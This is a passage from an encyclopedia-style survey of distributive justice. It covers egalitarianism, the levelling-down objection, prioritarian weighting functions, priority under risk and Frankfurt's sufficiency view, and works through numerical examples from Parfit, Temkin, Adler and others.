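With a weight above 1, the formula ranks a distribution with half the population at 150 and half at 200 below one with everyone at 150, although the first is better for half the population and worse for nobody. Parfit calls people who accept some judgments of this kind strong egalitarians. Moderate egalitarians agree that the inequality is bad, but think the benefits outweigh it whenever nobody loses. They therefore accept the Pareto condition, which strong egalitarians reject.

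Critics have called the moderate view trivial, arguing that equality never affects how it ranks outcomes. Parfit replies that although moderates must prefer half the people at 100 and half at 200 to everyone at 100, they can still rank half at 70 and half at 200 below everyone at 100. They can do so even though the better off gain more than three times what the worse off lose. He explains that when nobody loses, inequality can grow a great deal only if some people gain a great deal, so the benefits and the loss of equality increase roughly together.

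The gain in well-being and the loss of equality are not always proportionate, as the philosopher Shelly Kagan suggested to Parfit. With a weight of 0.6, the formula gives the verdicts Parfit wants, scoring the three outcomes at 100, 120 and 96. Suppose one person in a thousand rises from 100 to 200 while everyone else stays at 100. The average level rises by 0.1 and the average gap by almost 0.2, so the value falls by about 0.02 although nobody has lost anything. Avoiding this requires a weight of no more than about 0.5. But at 0.5 the outcome with half at 70 scores 102.5, which makes it better than everyone at 100. Parfit replies to Kagan that on the more plausible measures the loss of equality would not be great. The loss is small here, but the gain is even smaller. A moderate who wants both verdicts has to measure inequality in a way that gives less weight to a single person's lead over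 everyone else.

The difficulty is worse for a measure that Temkin once defended, which adds up the gaps between all pairs instead of averaging them. Temkin argued that if one person's undeserved disadvantage is bad, the same disadvantage for two people must be worse. Gustafsson tests this with a population in which one person has a well-being of 2 and everyone else has 1. In a population of a million, there are 999,999 gaps of one unit, and lowering the first person to 1 would remove them all while reducing total well-being by only one unit. To avoid recommending this, a pluralist must count a unit of inequality as less than about a millionth of a unit of benefit. This limit falls as the population grows, so Gustafsson concludes that on the additive measure the weight of inequality must be zero or arbitrarily close to it. Averaging the gaps avoids this result but gives up the idea that each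 additional disadvantaged person makes matters worse by the same amount.

### Telic and deontic egalitarianism

The formula shows how much someone cares about equality but not why. Telic egalitarians object to inequality in itself, though often only when some people are worse off "through no fault or choice of theirs", a qualification that luck egalitarian theories develop. Deontic egalitarians usually object on grounds of justice.

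Deontic egalitarians are concerned with comparative justice, in which a person's complaint depends on how others are treated. People who are left out when others receive a share of a common good have this kind of complaint, whereas people who are denied what they deserve have a complaint whatever happened to others. Parfit adds that giving people what they deserve could also produce equality, if everyone were equally deserving, but equality would then be a by-product and not the aim.

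The two views differ most over inequalities that nobody caused. Suppose we are about to divide some resources equally when a gust of wind scatters them unevenly. A telic egalitarian has a reason to redistribute them, since the result is bad however it came about. Deontic egalitarians may have no such reason. They may believe only that *if* we distribute something, we should distribute it equally, and in this case nobody distributed the resources. Parfit attributes a position of this kind to the philosopher David Gauthier, who allows that a distributor of natural assets might have to give equal shares but does not object when those assets are unequal by nature.

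Deontic views can also be narrower in scope. Some contractarian versions base justice on mutual benefit, so only people who help to produce goods have claims to share them. That leaves out children, future generations and people too disabled to contribute. Other versions cover everyone in a community but no one outside it. Parfit notes that, since the largest inequalities are global, an egalitarian of this sort may favour less redistribution worldwide than a utilitarian would.

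Telic egalitarianism has its own uncomfortable implications. If it is bad that some people can see and others cannot, there is a reason to take one eye from each sighted person and give it to someone blind. Parfit imagines a genetic change after which everyone is born a twin and one twin is always blind. He is inclined to think that a universal policy of transplanting one eye from the sighted twin to the blind twin at birth would be justified. Those who disagree can appeal to a right to keep one's organs. A telic egalitarian can accept this right, provided she still thinks that one eye each would be better in one respect. That is easy to believe here because the blind twins would gain so much.

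### The Divided World

Parfit separates the badness of inequality from the badness of its effects by imagining a world in which two halves of humanity do not know of each other, perhaps because nobody has yet crossed the Atlantic. In one state, half the people are at 100 and half at 200. In the other, everyone is at 140. The unequal state has the higher average, 150 against 140, because in a move to equality the better off would lose 60 and the worse off would gain only 40.

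Nobody in the unequal state can envy, dominate or look down on anyone in the other half. Anyone who thinks this state worse *because of its inequality* must therefore think that inequality is bad in itself. On the formula above, the equal state is better whenever the weight is more than 0.2. A deontic egalitarian cannot give this verdict, because nobody has done wrong and so there is no injustice.

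In *Are egalitarians really vulnerable to the Levelling-Down Objection and the Divided World*, Subramanian (2011) defends egalitarians against Parfit's use of the divided-world example. In later work, Subramanian argues that egalitarian reasons can support the smaller, equal sum even in a divided world. This is correct, but other reasons can support it too. Parfit's alternative, the priority view, favours everyone at 140 because benefits to people at a lower level matter more, regardless of who else exists. A preference for 140 is therefore poor evidence of a concern with gaps. A clearer test would compare half at 100 and half at 200 with everyone at 100, which leaves the worse off where they are. Only a concern with gaps could then favour equality.

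### The levelling-down objection

That comparison is a case of levelling down, and many philosophers think it refutes telic egalitarianism. The objection runs as follows.

1. If inequality is bad in itself, then any change that removes it makes things better in at least one respect.
2. Some changes remove inequality without being better for anyone in any respect.
3. A change cannot make things better in any respect unless it is better for someone in some respect.
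4. Therefore, some changes remove inequality without making things better in any respect.
5. Therefore, inequality is not bad in itself.

The standard illustration of the levelling-down objection is a world in which half the people are blind. Blinding the sighted would remove the inequality and help no one. Pluralists reply that they do not recommend it, because the harm is far greater than the gain in equality. Temkin writes, "Equality is not all that matters. But it matters some." Subramanian argues that the objection is serious only for people who value nothing but equality. But the objection is that blinding the sighted would not be better in any respect, and pluralists deny that too. Parfit similarly argues that if an earthquake reduces the rich to the level of the poor, a pluralist must count this as good news in one way.

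Another version of the objection concerns what we ought to do, all things considered. According to *Egalitarian nonconsequentialism and the levelling down objection* (2018), telic egalitarians face the charge that their view implies we ought sometimes to reduce inequality even when nobody benefits, and the usual appeal to pluralism does not answer this charge adequately. The arithmetic above gives one reason to doubt that appeal. Pluralism does not by itself keep the weight of equality low enough to rule out levelling down, and a pluralist who sets the weight at 2 will recommend levelling down quite often.

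The second premise of the argument is the easiest to doubt in practice. *Priority and Position* points out that for positional goods, whose value to one person depends on how much others have, a concern for absolute well-being alone gives a reason for equal shares. Temkin notes that a gain in equality also benefits anyone deeply committed to equality, if people's lives go better when their deepest desires are fulfilled. John Broome has argued that suffering an injustice is bad for a person even if it makes no other difference to her. If unfair inequality is such an injustice, removing it always benefits the worse off.

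But the argument needs only one case in which nobody benefits, and the Divided World can provide one. Suppose the better-off half falls from 200 to 100, while the other half remains unaware that they ever existed. Parfit holds that, on every plausible account of self-interest, it is not bad for me that other people are better off without my knowing it. The worse off would gain by *rising* to the others' level, but that is a different change from lowering the better off. The second premise therefore holds unless Broome is right about injustice.

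### Must an improvement be better for someone?

Temkin thinks the objection gets most of its force from its third premise, which he calls the Slogan. He thinks many other arguments in philosophy and economics also rely on the Slogan, including Nozick's suggestion that third parties have no complaint about the payments to Wilt Chamberlain because their own shares have not changed.

One of Temkin's counterexamples is a version of Parfit's non-identity problem. A generation can use up natural resources and have children now, or conserve them and have children a few years later. If it uses them up, the parents do a little better, but their children do much worse than the later children would have done. The later children would be different people, so the children who are born cannot say that the other policy would have been better for them. Nobody is worse off under the wasteful policy, yet it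 seems clearly worse. Defenders of the premise can answer that it applies only when the same people exist either way, as in cases of levelling down.

In Temkin's other main example, the same people exist in both outcomes. Saints in an afterlife fare well and sinners badly, as each deserves. The sinners' welfare then rises far above the saints', say from 20 to 95 (the figures are invented), while the saints stay at 80. This change is better for the sinners and worse for nobody, but most people would still think it bad in one respect for the worst murderers to fare better than the most benign saints. If they are right, something can be bad in one respect without being bad for anyone.

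Broome replies that the change *is* bad for the saints, because they suffer an injustice. Temkin finds this hard to believe if the saints know nothing of the sinners, or are simply glad for them. Broome's reply also weakens the objection to equality. If an injustice can harm saints who never notice it, then inequality can harm the worse off in the same way, and levelling down does benefit someone. Broadening what counts as "better for someone" can therefore defend the third premise against the saints example, but it also lets an egalitarian challenge the second premise.

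Temkin also removes the saints from the example and imagines a world of sinners only, who fare better than even saints would deserve. Nobody could claim that this is bad for the sinners. Broome answers that retributive justice concerns only how people fare compared with one another, so a world of flourishing sinners contains no injustice. Temkin responds that ordinary views about punishment are not only comparative. We think that, whatever happens to anyone else, a penalty can be too harsh for the offence and punishing an innocent person is wrong.

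Parfit rejects retribution but thinks that comparing it with equality still helps egalitarians. On the retributive view, Hitler's suffering for his crimes would have made things better even if nobody else had ever learned of it. Parfit denies this because he does not believe in the sort of free will that would make people deserve to suffer. Denying it merely because the suffering would not have been good for Hitler would seem inadequate. If being good for no one is not a sufficient objection to retribution, it is unclear why it should be a sufficient objection to equality.

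These examples make the third premise doubtful as a general truth, but they do not show that levelling down is good in any respect. A critic can drop the premise and rely directly on the judgment that there is nothing good about blinding the sighted. Parfit thinks this judgment has more force than the general premise, and considers the objection strong but not decisive. Temkin replies that an insistent denial is not an argument, and that it is surely unfair for some people to be blind while others can see. Each side has an intuition that the other lacks. The egalitarian intuition is easier to share when we ask whether it is unfair that only some people are blind than when we ask whether universal blindness would be any improvement.

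### Equality as a share of what is available

Christiano and Braynen (2008), in *Inequality, injustice and levelling down*, reject the first premise. They distinguish a "purely structural" conception of equality, which corresponds to the pattern defined at the start of this section, from their own "common good" conception. On their conception, the ideal is to take the total from the feasible distribution with the highest average and divide it equally. Actual distributions are more unjust the further they are from this ideal.

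Suppose two people could have (100, 200), (140, 140) or (100, 100). The highest average is 150, so the ideal is (150, 150), even though it may not be attainable. Levelling (100, 200) down to (100, 100) removes the gap but leaves both people 50 short of the ideal. Christiano and Braynen conclude that justice gives no reason to level down, because their rule for measuring distance from the ideal always counts a distribution as less unjust if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off.

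Only some measures of distance produce this result. If we add up how far each person is from 150, both (100, 200) and (100, 100) are 100 units away, so levelling down makes no difference. But (100, 150) is only 50 units away, so lowering the better-off person from 200 to 150 would count as an improvement. Counting only shortfalls doesn't solve the problem, since (100, 200) and (100, 150) would then tie. The rule must give some weight to benefits above the equal share. An opponent could say that it then combines equality with a concern for total benefit and is not a principle of equality. Christiano and Braynen can answer that people want equal shares of a good because it is good to have, so a principle of equality should take into account how much of it there is. Whichever description is right, they escape the objection only by giving up the idea that smaller gaps are always an improvement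 in one respect.

### Equality without intrinsic value

In *What Should Egalitarians Believe?*, O'Neill (2008) accepts that inequality is not bad in itself but denies that this defeats egalitarianism. On O'Neill's "non-intrinsic" view, inequality is bad because it creates stigmatising differences in status, gives some people power over others, weakens self-respect, encourages servility and undermines fraternal relations. These reasons are specifically egalitarian because each describes a way of failing to live together as equals. O'Neill contrasts them with the humanitarian aim of relieving suffering, which people with no interest in equality can share.

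The view is not telic in Parfit's sense, because it doesn't treat gaps as bad in themselves. Nor is it deontic, since it can condemn an inequality that results from an earthquake or bad luck if the inequality leads to domination. Its scope depends on where people can affect one another, so it covers relations across borders but not the Divided World or the Inca peasants, with whom we have no social relations.

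O'Neill tests this view on cases of levelling down. Suppose half the people in a class-ridden society have a well-being of 100 and half have 150, and the society could become one of equals with everyone at 99. O'Neill thinks this would be better in one respect, because it would end servility and domination, even though everyone would be worse off overall. He also holds that egalitarian relations have some value beyond what they do for any individual. In a second case, everyone falls to 75 and the two groups take turns oppressing each other. O'Neill sees no gain here, because servility and domination remain even though well-being is now equal, whereas a telic egalitarian must see one.

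O'Neill also rejects Parfit's claim that deontic egalitarians escape the objection. If justice gives us a duty to promote equality, it can give us a reason to level down. Parfit's deontic egalitarian can reply that the worse off have a claim to rise to the level of others but no claim to bring others down. O'Neill regards that position as egalitarian only in a weak sense, since it permits any inequality that we cannot remove by raising the worse off.

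The non-intrinsic view clearly explains why gaps matter, but it makes the pattern depend on facts about society. O'Neill relies on what he calls a "deep social fact", that large reductions in inequality almost always improve social relations and that such improvements generally require them. This is plausible for wealth and power but less so for differences in cheerfulness or physical health, and the link may be weak where the gaps are small. On this view, a list of levels is evidence about how people live together, and equality of shares works more like one of Timmer's midlevel principles than an ideal pattern.

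### Why unaffected people matter

Telic egalitarians also have to give up separability, the condition that people whose levels are the same in both options should not affect the ranking. Suppose one of three people could be at 6 or at 10, while the other two stay where they are. If the other two are at 6, the options are (6, 6, 6) and (10, 6, 6), and the first person creates inequality by rising to 10. If they are at 10, the options are (6, 10, 10) and (10, 10, 10), and she removes inequality by making the same gain. Any measure that treats full equality as the least unequal distribution must rank her being at 6 as less unequal in the first case and more unequal in the second, although the cases differ only in the levels of the two people the choice does not affect.

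The reversal can carry over to judgments that also count total benefit. In the earlier choice between (5, 5, 5) and (10, 3, 5), with a weight of 0.5 in the pluralist formula, the equal distribution scores 5 and the unequal one about 4.4. If the third person is instead at 80 in both options, (10, 3, 80) scores higher, at about 13.9 compared with about 13.3 for (5, 5, 80). Choosing 10 and 3 over 5 and 5 adds 14 units to the sum of the three gaps in the first case but only 4 in the second, because the person who rises to 10 also moves closer to the person at 80.

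Egalitarians accept this because equality is, in Temkin's words, "essentially comparative". Whether a person at 6 is worse off than others depends on the others' levels, so anyone who cares about gaps should expect those levels to matter. Egalitarians object that separability assumes each person's level can be judged on its own.

How serious this problem is depends on the scope of the view. If inequality matters only among people who live together, an official needs to know how the rest of the community is doing before ranking two policies, which seems reasonable. If it matters among everyone who ever lives, the better policy today could depend on how well off Stone Age hunter-gatherers were, although nothing we do can affect them.

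## Priority to the worse off

Nagel offered the example of the two children as a test of equality. He wrote that moving to the city would be "an egalitarian decision", since it is more urgent to help the handicapped child even though the healthy one has more to gain. Parfit noticed two possible explanations for this urgency. One is that the gap between the children is smaller in the city, where it is 10, at (20, 10), than in the suburb, where it is 16, at (25, 9). The other is that the handicapped child is badly off, and a benefit matters more when it goes to someone at a low level. People who accept the second explanation can prefer the city without caring about the gap. Parfit called their position the Priority View, and most philosophers now call it prioritarianism.

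In *Another Defence of the Priority View*, Parfit (2012) explains the difference with an analogy. Mountaineers find it harder to breathe the higher they climb, whether or not anyone else is lower down. Similarly, prioritarians think helping Nagel's second child would matter just as much if he had no healthy sibling.

### Weighting benefits by level

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on prioritarianism defines the pattern with a formula:

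value = *g*(*x*₁) + *g*(*x*₂) + … + *g*(*x*ₙ)

The function *g* converts a person's level into moral value. It always rises with that level, so any benefit makes an outcome better. It is also strictly concave, so each further unit adds less than the one before. If *g* is the square root, raising one person from 4 to 9 increases *g* from 2 to 3, and raising another from 25 to 36 increases it from 5 to 6. Both changes add 1 to the total, so a 5-unit benefit to the worse-off person counts the same as an 11-unit benefit to the better-off one.

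Giving priority to the worse off is different from recognising that money is less useful to people who have more of it, though the two are easily confused. Suppose a person's well-being is the square root of her income in thousands of pounds. Raising her well-being from 4 to 9 then means raising her income from £16,000 to £81,000, and raising it from 25 to 36 means raising her income from £625,000 to £1,296,000. A unit of well-being costs on average £13,000 for the poorer person and £61,000 for the richer one, so a utilitarian would already favour the poorer. Under the priority view, each of the poorer person's units also counts 2.2 times as much as each of the richer person's.

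John Broome has questioned whether this second step is real. If we relabelled the square roots as the true amounts of well-being, the formula would become a simple sum, and the prioritarian would be a utilitarian with an unusual way of measuring well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry answers that the relabelling changes the sizes of the benefits. On the new scale, rising from 4 to 9 is as large a benefit as rising from 25 to 36, though we first supposed it was less than half as large. This answer requires a way to measure benefits that does not already include moral weights. Parfit does not try to show that one exists, but he notes that egalitarians need it too, since they also think that a smaller benefit can do more to improve an outcome.

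### How strong the priority should be

Any rising, strictly concave function will serve as *g*, so someone who accepts priority still has to choose its strength. Economists often use a family of functions named after Anthony Atkinson:

*g*(*x*) = *x*^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ), or ln *x* when γ = 1

The number γ (gamma) sets the strength of the priority. A small benefit to someone at level *x* has a weight of 1/*x*^γ, so a higher γ makes the weight fall faster as *x* rises. This family of functions works only for positive levels. The table applies it to Nagel's children. The table omits a factor of 2 from the square root, which doesn't change the ranking.

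| γ | *g*(*x*) | City (20, 10) | Suburb (25, 9) | Weight of a small benefit at 10, compared with one at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *x* (the sum) | 30 | 34 | 1 |
| 0.5 | √*x* | 7.63 | 8.00 | 1.4 |
| 1 | ln *x* | 5.30 | 5.42 | 2 |
| 2 | −1/*x* | −0.1500 | −0.1511 | 4 |

The suburb ranks higher with square-root and logarithmic weights, as it does with the sum. The city ranks higher only with −1/*x*, and only narrowly. The ranking reverses when γ is about 1.9. A prioritarian can therefore choose either the city or the suburb in the case Parfit used to introduce the view.

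Someone who is sure that the family should move to the city might conclude that γ must be at least 1.9. But when γ is 2, a small benefit to a person at 10 counts 100 times as much as the same benefit to a person at 100. Anyone who finds that excessive has to accept the move to the suburb or look for a different type of curve. Nagel said only that the healthy child would gain substantially more. Parfit's figures are a demanding test because they make the healthy child's gain five times as large. In Parfit's later examples, the better-off person would gain only slightly more.

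As γ rises without limit, the ranking approaches maximin. At any finite value of γ, benefits still add up, so enough small gains to better-off people can outweigh a large loss to someone badly off. The philosopher Roger Crisp objected to this, as Adler, Bossert and colleagues (2025) note in *Ex post approaches to prioritarianism and sufficientarianism*. His Beverly Hills case raises a separate doubt about whether the worse off should still have priority when everyone involved is rich.

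Prioritarians also have to decide over what period to measure a person's well-being. Parfit imagines that Ruth is suffering now but has had a better life overall than Jane, who is happy now. We could relieve some of Ruth's suffering or give Jane a slightly greater benefit. Jane has priority if we compare their whole lives, but Ruth does if we compare how they are now. Some prioritarians give weight to both.

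### Pigou-Dalton and individual claims

A prioritarian ranking satisfies all five conditions. Anonymity holds because the same function applies to everyone, Pareto because the function rises, and continuity because its strictly concave curve has no jumps. Pigou-Dalton holds because a transfer moves units from a flatter part of the curve to a steeper part. Separability holds because someone whose level is the same in both options adds the same amount to both totals. Conversely, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, any ranking that satisfies all five must be prioritarian. Utilitarians reject Pigou-Dalton, so their dispute with prioritarians is over whether that condition is right.

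Adler defends giving priority to the worse off with an idea from Nagel's work, that each person has a claim in favour of whichever distribution makes her better off. Suppose Iris is at 10 and Juan is at 2, and a transfer would put them at 7 and 5. Iris has a claim against the transfer and Juan has one for it. Nobody else is affected, so nobody else has a claim. Each has 3 units at stake, so the amount at stake cannot make either claim stronger. If a person's level affects the strength of her claim, Juan's claim must be stronger, because he is below Iris both before and after the transfer. Adler adds the condition that the two have been equally prudent, so that Juan is not responsible for being worse off.

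The argument rests on a condition that a utilitarian will reject if she thinks that only the size of a benefit matters. She will say that the two claims are equal. But she then has to explain why Juan's being so much worse off should make no difference. The argument also supports less than Nagel's judgment requires, since Pigou-Dalton does not cover cases where the worse off person gains 1 unit and the better off person loses 5.

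Adler concedes that two popular alternative ways of thinking about justice do not clearly support the condition. One, which Rawls and Harsanyi used, is to consider what people would choose if they did not know which position they would occupy. The other is Temkin's theory of the complaints that worse-off people have. Adler argues in response that both are poor frameworks for distributive justice.

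### Separability and the comparison with equality

Egalitarians can accept the Pigou-Dalton principle, because a transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one narrows the gap between them without reducing the total. They disagree with prioritarians about separability, the principle that people who are equally well off in two distributions should not affect how those distributions are ranked. With the prioritarian function *g*(*x*) = −1/*x*, the pair (5, 5) scores −0.40 and (10, 3) scores −0.43. Adding a third person at 5 lowers both totals by 0.20, and adding one at 80 lowers both by about 0.01, so (5, 5) ranks higher in both cases. The pluralist formula for equality reversed the ranking of the same pair when the third person moved from 5 to 80.

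Adler and colleagues defend separability with the example of Cleopatra. They argue that if archaeologists proved that illness had made her life miserable, this should not influence public policy today. Like the example of the Stone Age hunter-gatherers, this counts only against egalitarians who include the dead when they assess inequality.

In other ways, equality and priority are closer than they look. With square-root weights, (16, 4) scores 4 + 2 = 6, the same as (9, 9). Economists call 9 the equally distributed equivalent of (16, 4), the level that would be just as good if everyone had it. The actual total is 20, but the distribution is only as good as an equal one totalling 18, so we can describe the 2-unit difference as a penalty for inequality. Ranking every distribution by its total minus this penalty gives the same order as adding up square roots. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy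 entry cites a theorem that allows the same kind of translation for every prioritarian ranking. An egalitarian who measured inequality in this way would agree with the prioritarian about every choice and disagree only about the reasons.

### Does priority escape the levelling-down objection?

The reasons matter when we ask whether levelling down makes anything better. Suppose the better-off person in (16, 4) falls to 4. The sum of square roots drops from 6 to 4 and nobody gains, so the prioritarian sees no improvement in any respect. For the egalitarian with the same ranking, the fall also removes the penalty of 2, so she has to call it an improvement in one respect.

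Ingmar Persson and Campbell Brown have argued that prioritarians face the levelling-down objection too. Weber (2014) reports and answers both arguments in *Prioritarianism*. Persson points out that levelling down raises the *average* moral value of people's benefits. In the example, 20 units of well-being with a moral value of 6 average 0.3 per unit, while 8 units with a value of 4 average 0.5. Weber replies that prioritarians attach no importance to this average. Levelling down might also raise people's average height, and prioritarians have no reason to welcome that either. Brown argues that prioritarians are committed to calling the levelled-down state better in respect of equality. Weber similarly replies that equality has no value of its own in their theory.

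These replies succeed, but they show that the prioritarian's advantage is narrow and lies only in her reasons. An egalitarian can share her ranking, so the advantage does not affect the choice of policy.

Levelling down can come out better on one reading of "priority". Weber describes a case with two steps, which I simplify here with invented figures. Three people begin at (10, 5, 5), move to (5, 4, 14), and then move to (5, 5, 5). Each person's whole gain or loss is weighted by 1/*x*², where *x* is her level before that step. In the first step, the third person's gain of 9 counts for 0.36 and the two losses count for 0.09 in total. In the second, the gain of 1 counts for about 0.06 and the loss of 9 for about 0.05. Both steps look like improvements, yet together they only lower the first person from 10 to 5.

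The mistake is to give a large change a single weight. This weights all nine of the third person's units at level 5 when she gains them and at level 14 when she loses them. The standard formula weights each unit at the level where it falls. With *g*(*x*) = −1/*x*, which gives the same weights for very small changes, the three distributions score −0.50, −0.52 and −0.60, so each step makes things worse.

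### Weighting before or after the fact

Most choices involve risk, and prioritarians can deal with it in more than one way. *Ex post* (after-the-fact) priority applies the weights to the levels people end up with in each possible outcome, then averages the results by probability. *Ex ante* (before-the-fact) priority applies the weights to each person's expected level.

In this example, two people, Carlie and Dave, face three prospects involving a fair coin toss. In the first, both get 50 however the coin lands. In the second, Carlie gets 80 and Dave 20 on heads, and the reverse on tails. In the third, both get 80 on heads and 20 on tails. Each person's expected level is 50 in every case. The table uses square-root weights, and its last column averages the equally distributed equivalents of the possible outcomes, an approach that the economist Marc Fleurbaey developed.

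| Prospect | After the fact | Before the fact | Average equally distributed equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 each for certain | 14.14 | 14.14 | 50 |
| Opposite fates | 13.42 | 14.14 | 45 |
| Shared fates | 13.42 | 14.14 | 50 |

Suppose the certain level falls from 50 to 49. Before-the-fact priority now ranks the opposite fates higher, because each person can still expect 50. But however the coin lands, one person will end up at 80 and the other at 20, which prioritarians rank below 49 each. After-the-fact priority ranks 49 each higher, even though both Carlie and Dave can expect it to be worse for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry shows that, in some cases, every prioritarian rule must favor either a gamble that is certain to turn out worse by its own ranking or an option that everyone can expect to be worse for them. Utilitarians face no such conflict, since the total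 is 100 however the coin lands.

The conflict between after-the-fact priority and people's prospects assumes that a gamble is exactly as good for a person as her expected well-being. If the gamble were worse for her than that, by exactly the amount *g* described, there would be no conflict.

Adler and colleagues make the strongest formal case for weighting after the fact. They prove that, with at least three people, it is the only approach that satisfies five conditions. The first three are continuity and, for outcomes without risk, Pareto and Pigou-Dalton. The fourth, which before-the-fact priority fails, requires us to rank prospects by the expected value of their outcomes. The fifth, a version of separability, requires us to ignore people who fare the same under both options however events turn out. The five conditions together imply anonymity, so the proof does not have to assume it.

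After-the-fact priority prefers a certain 49 each to the gamble in which Carlie and Dave share a fate, although both expect more from the gamble and it cannot leave either worse off than the other. Fleurbaey's approach avoids this problem because it ranks the gamble as equal to a certain 50 each. However, Adler and colleagues prove that avoiding the problem is incompatible with separability if we also prefer equal outcomes to unequal ones with the same total.

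Their reasoning applies to Carlie and Dave. If the shared gamble is as good as a certain 50 each, and a certain 50 each is better than opposite fates, then shared fates are better than opposite fates. So if Carlie gets 80 on heads, it is better that Dave gets his 80 on heads too. Carlie's own prospect is the same whether she gets her 80 on heads or tails, so separability implies that it is better that Dave gets his 80 on heads even if Carlie gets hers on tails. But then opposite fates are better than shared fates, which contradicts the earlier conclusion.

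Someone who wants people to share the same fate should therefore give up separability under risk. Adler and colleagues reply that moving Dave's good result from heads to tails changes nobody's prospects, so a rule that counts the move as making things worse does not fully respect those prospects either.

### One person's risk and two people's interests

Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve argue that it is a mistake to give priority to the worse off when a choice affects only one person. Weber sets out their main pair of cases. A young adult will soon develop one of two equally likely impairments. One would confine her to bed, and the other would make it difficult for her to walk more than two kilometres. She can have only one treatment, and must have it before anyone knows which impairment she will develop. One treatment would cure the slight impairment. The other would reduce the very severe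 impairment, so that she could leave her bed but would need help to sit up or move about. She is indifferent between the treatments, which Otsuka and Voorhoeve take to mean that the expected benefits are equal. They conclude that a stranger choosing for her should be indifferent too.

Suppose instead that the stranger is choosing for a group, half of whom will develop each impairment. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think the stranger should now help those who face the very severe one. A single person who bears the whole risk is compensated for the chance of remaining in bed by the chance of a full cure, but in a group, those who remain in bed get nothing in return for someone else's cure. After-the-fact priority gives extra weight to treating the severe impairment in both cases, so they argue that it fails to account for the separateness of persons.

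According to Weber, O'Neill argues that the young adult's indifference shows only that the treatments are equally valuable *to her*, and that a benefit can still have more moral value when she would otherwise be very badly off. This position is consistent, but it restates the prioritarian view and gives people with the opposite intuition little reason to change their minds.

Parfit's challenge is more direct. Tom and Ted are strangers, one at 10 and the other at 80, and we don't know which is which. We can either raise the worse-off man to 20 or raise the better-off man to 91. The second option gives each man a larger expected benefit, 5.5 units instead of 5, yet Otsuka agrees that we should help the man at 10. Now suppose only Tom is involved, and he is equally likely to be at 10 or at 80. His prospects are the same as before. If he turns out to be at 10 and we chose the option that would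 have helped him only at 80, Parfit thinks he has the same complaint in both cases.

Otsuka can answer that Tom's complaint was partly about Ted, who received a benefit that Tom needed more. When Tom is alone, nobody has received anything at his expense. Parfit thinks the presence of a rival is irrelevant to Tom's complaint, and further argument seems unlikely to settle this.

Parfit also points out that Otsuka and Voorhoeve set aside how everyone else is doing. In practice, if Tom is at 10, he is probably worse off than most people, so an egalitarian has a reason to help him too. To separate priority from equality, Parfit compares two hells. In one, fifteen people each suffer a hundred years of agony, or 1,500 years in total. In the other, a billion people each suffer for one minute, or about 1,900 years in total. Parfit thinks the first is clearly worse. Neither contains any inequality,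 so only priority can explain the judgment. But the two hells also contain very different numbers of people, and a prioritarian needs further principles to compare populations of different sizes.

Otsuka and Voorhoeve's main objection to prioritarianism concerns gambles that could leave someone worse off. In Parfit's version, Jack is 40 and can have either a treatment that will let him live to 70 or one that gives him an equal chance of living to 90 or to 60. Suppose a prioritarian thinks the gamble slightly better. In a second case, Jack and Jill will both live to 70 unless we take a gamble that is equally likely to lengthen Jill's life by twenty years or shorten Jack's by ten. The possible gain and loss are the same as before, so it seems the prioritarian must favour this gamble too. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think taking it would be wrong, because Jack would bear the risk of a loss when only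 Jill could gain.

Parfit accepts that the second gamble, between Jack and Jill, may be wrong, and says prioritarians can explain why if they also give weight to people's prospects. In the first gamble, which affects only Jack, his life expectancy is 75 and Jill will live to 70 regardless. In the second, his life expectancy is 65 and hers is 80. The total is 145 both times, but the second gamble leaves one person with much poorer prospects, so the reason to take it is weaker.

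This answers the objection by combining the two approaches to risk, but the combination conflicts with ranking acts by expected value. Parfit holds that it would be better to toss a coin to decide whether Jack or Jill should have the chance of extra years than to give it to either of them outright, even though the possible outcomes are equally good. Ranking by expected value rules this out, because a coin toss between two acts is never worth more than the better act. Parfit therefore has to abandon the fourth condition in the theorem of Adler and colleagues. He does not say exactly how to combine the two kinds of weight. If we simply add the first two columns of the table, opposite fates score 27.6 and 46 each for certain scores 27.1, so we would choose the coin toss even though 46 each is the better outcome whichever way the coin lands.

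Andrew Williams has proposed a simpler repair, which Lange (2016) calls restricted prioritarianism in *Restricted Prioritarianism or Competing Claims?*. The weights apply only when different people's interests conflict. When only one person's interests are at stake, we may maximise her expected well-being. This gives the verdicts that Otsuka and Voorhoeve want about the young adult and the group, while a person's claim still depends on her own level of well-being and not on how others fare.

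Lange objects that other people's levels do matter. In his example, a parent will have one of two pairs of twins, and the two pairs are equally likely. On a scale where 1 is full health, either Anne would be at 0.5 and her sister Betty at 0.2, or Chloe would be at 0.5 and her sister Daisy at 1. The parent must decide where to live before knowing which pair it will be. Moving to the coast would raise Anne to 0.7, and moving to the countryside would raise Chloe to 0.7. Neither move would help Betty or Daisy. Lange thinks the parent should choose the countryside, because Chloe would be worse off than her sister, while Anne would be better off than hers.

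Under restricted prioritarianism, the two moves are equally good, since Anne and Chloe start at the same level and would gain the same amount. A prioritarian can reasonably accept that result, because Anne's impairment is no easier to live with when Betty's is worse.

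## Sufficiency and its threshold

Suppose ten people each need at least five units of a medicine to live, and there are only forty units. An equal division gives everyone four, so everyone dies. Giving five units each to eight people and none to the other two would save eight lives. Harry Frankfurt used this example in "Equality as a Moral Ideal" (1987) to attack economic egalitarianism, the view that equality of money or goods is valuable in itself. He thought what matters morally is that each person has enough. If everyone did, it would be "of no moral consequence whether some had more than others".

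The example is weaker evidence for sufficiency than it looks, because it counts units of medicine, not benefit. Four units do a patient no more good than none. If survival is worth 50 units of well-being and death 0, the choice is between ten people at 0 and eight people at 50 with two at 0. Maximising the sum of well-being and giving priority to the worse off both favour the second option, since eight people gain and nobody loses. Only an egalitarian who gave equality enormous weight would let everyone die. Knight makes the same point with pills in *Enough Is Too Much*. If 100 pills end someone's severe pain and any more would be merely decorative, 100 will be an important number on every credible theory. Sufficiency is a separate pattern only if the threshold matters in its own right, not just because of what happens to people on either side of it.

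Frankfurt's own standard also has an awkward result in the example. By "enough" he meant an amount with which a person is content, or could reasonably be content, and he denied that bare survival qualifies. Chung (2016), in *Is Harry Frankfurt’s “Doctrine of Sufficiency” Sufficient?*, supposes that each of the ten people needs five units to live, but that they need 6, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 units to be content. The first six amounts add up to forty, so making as many people as possible content uses all the medicine on six people and lets four die, although eight could have lived.

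### Two theses and four rankings
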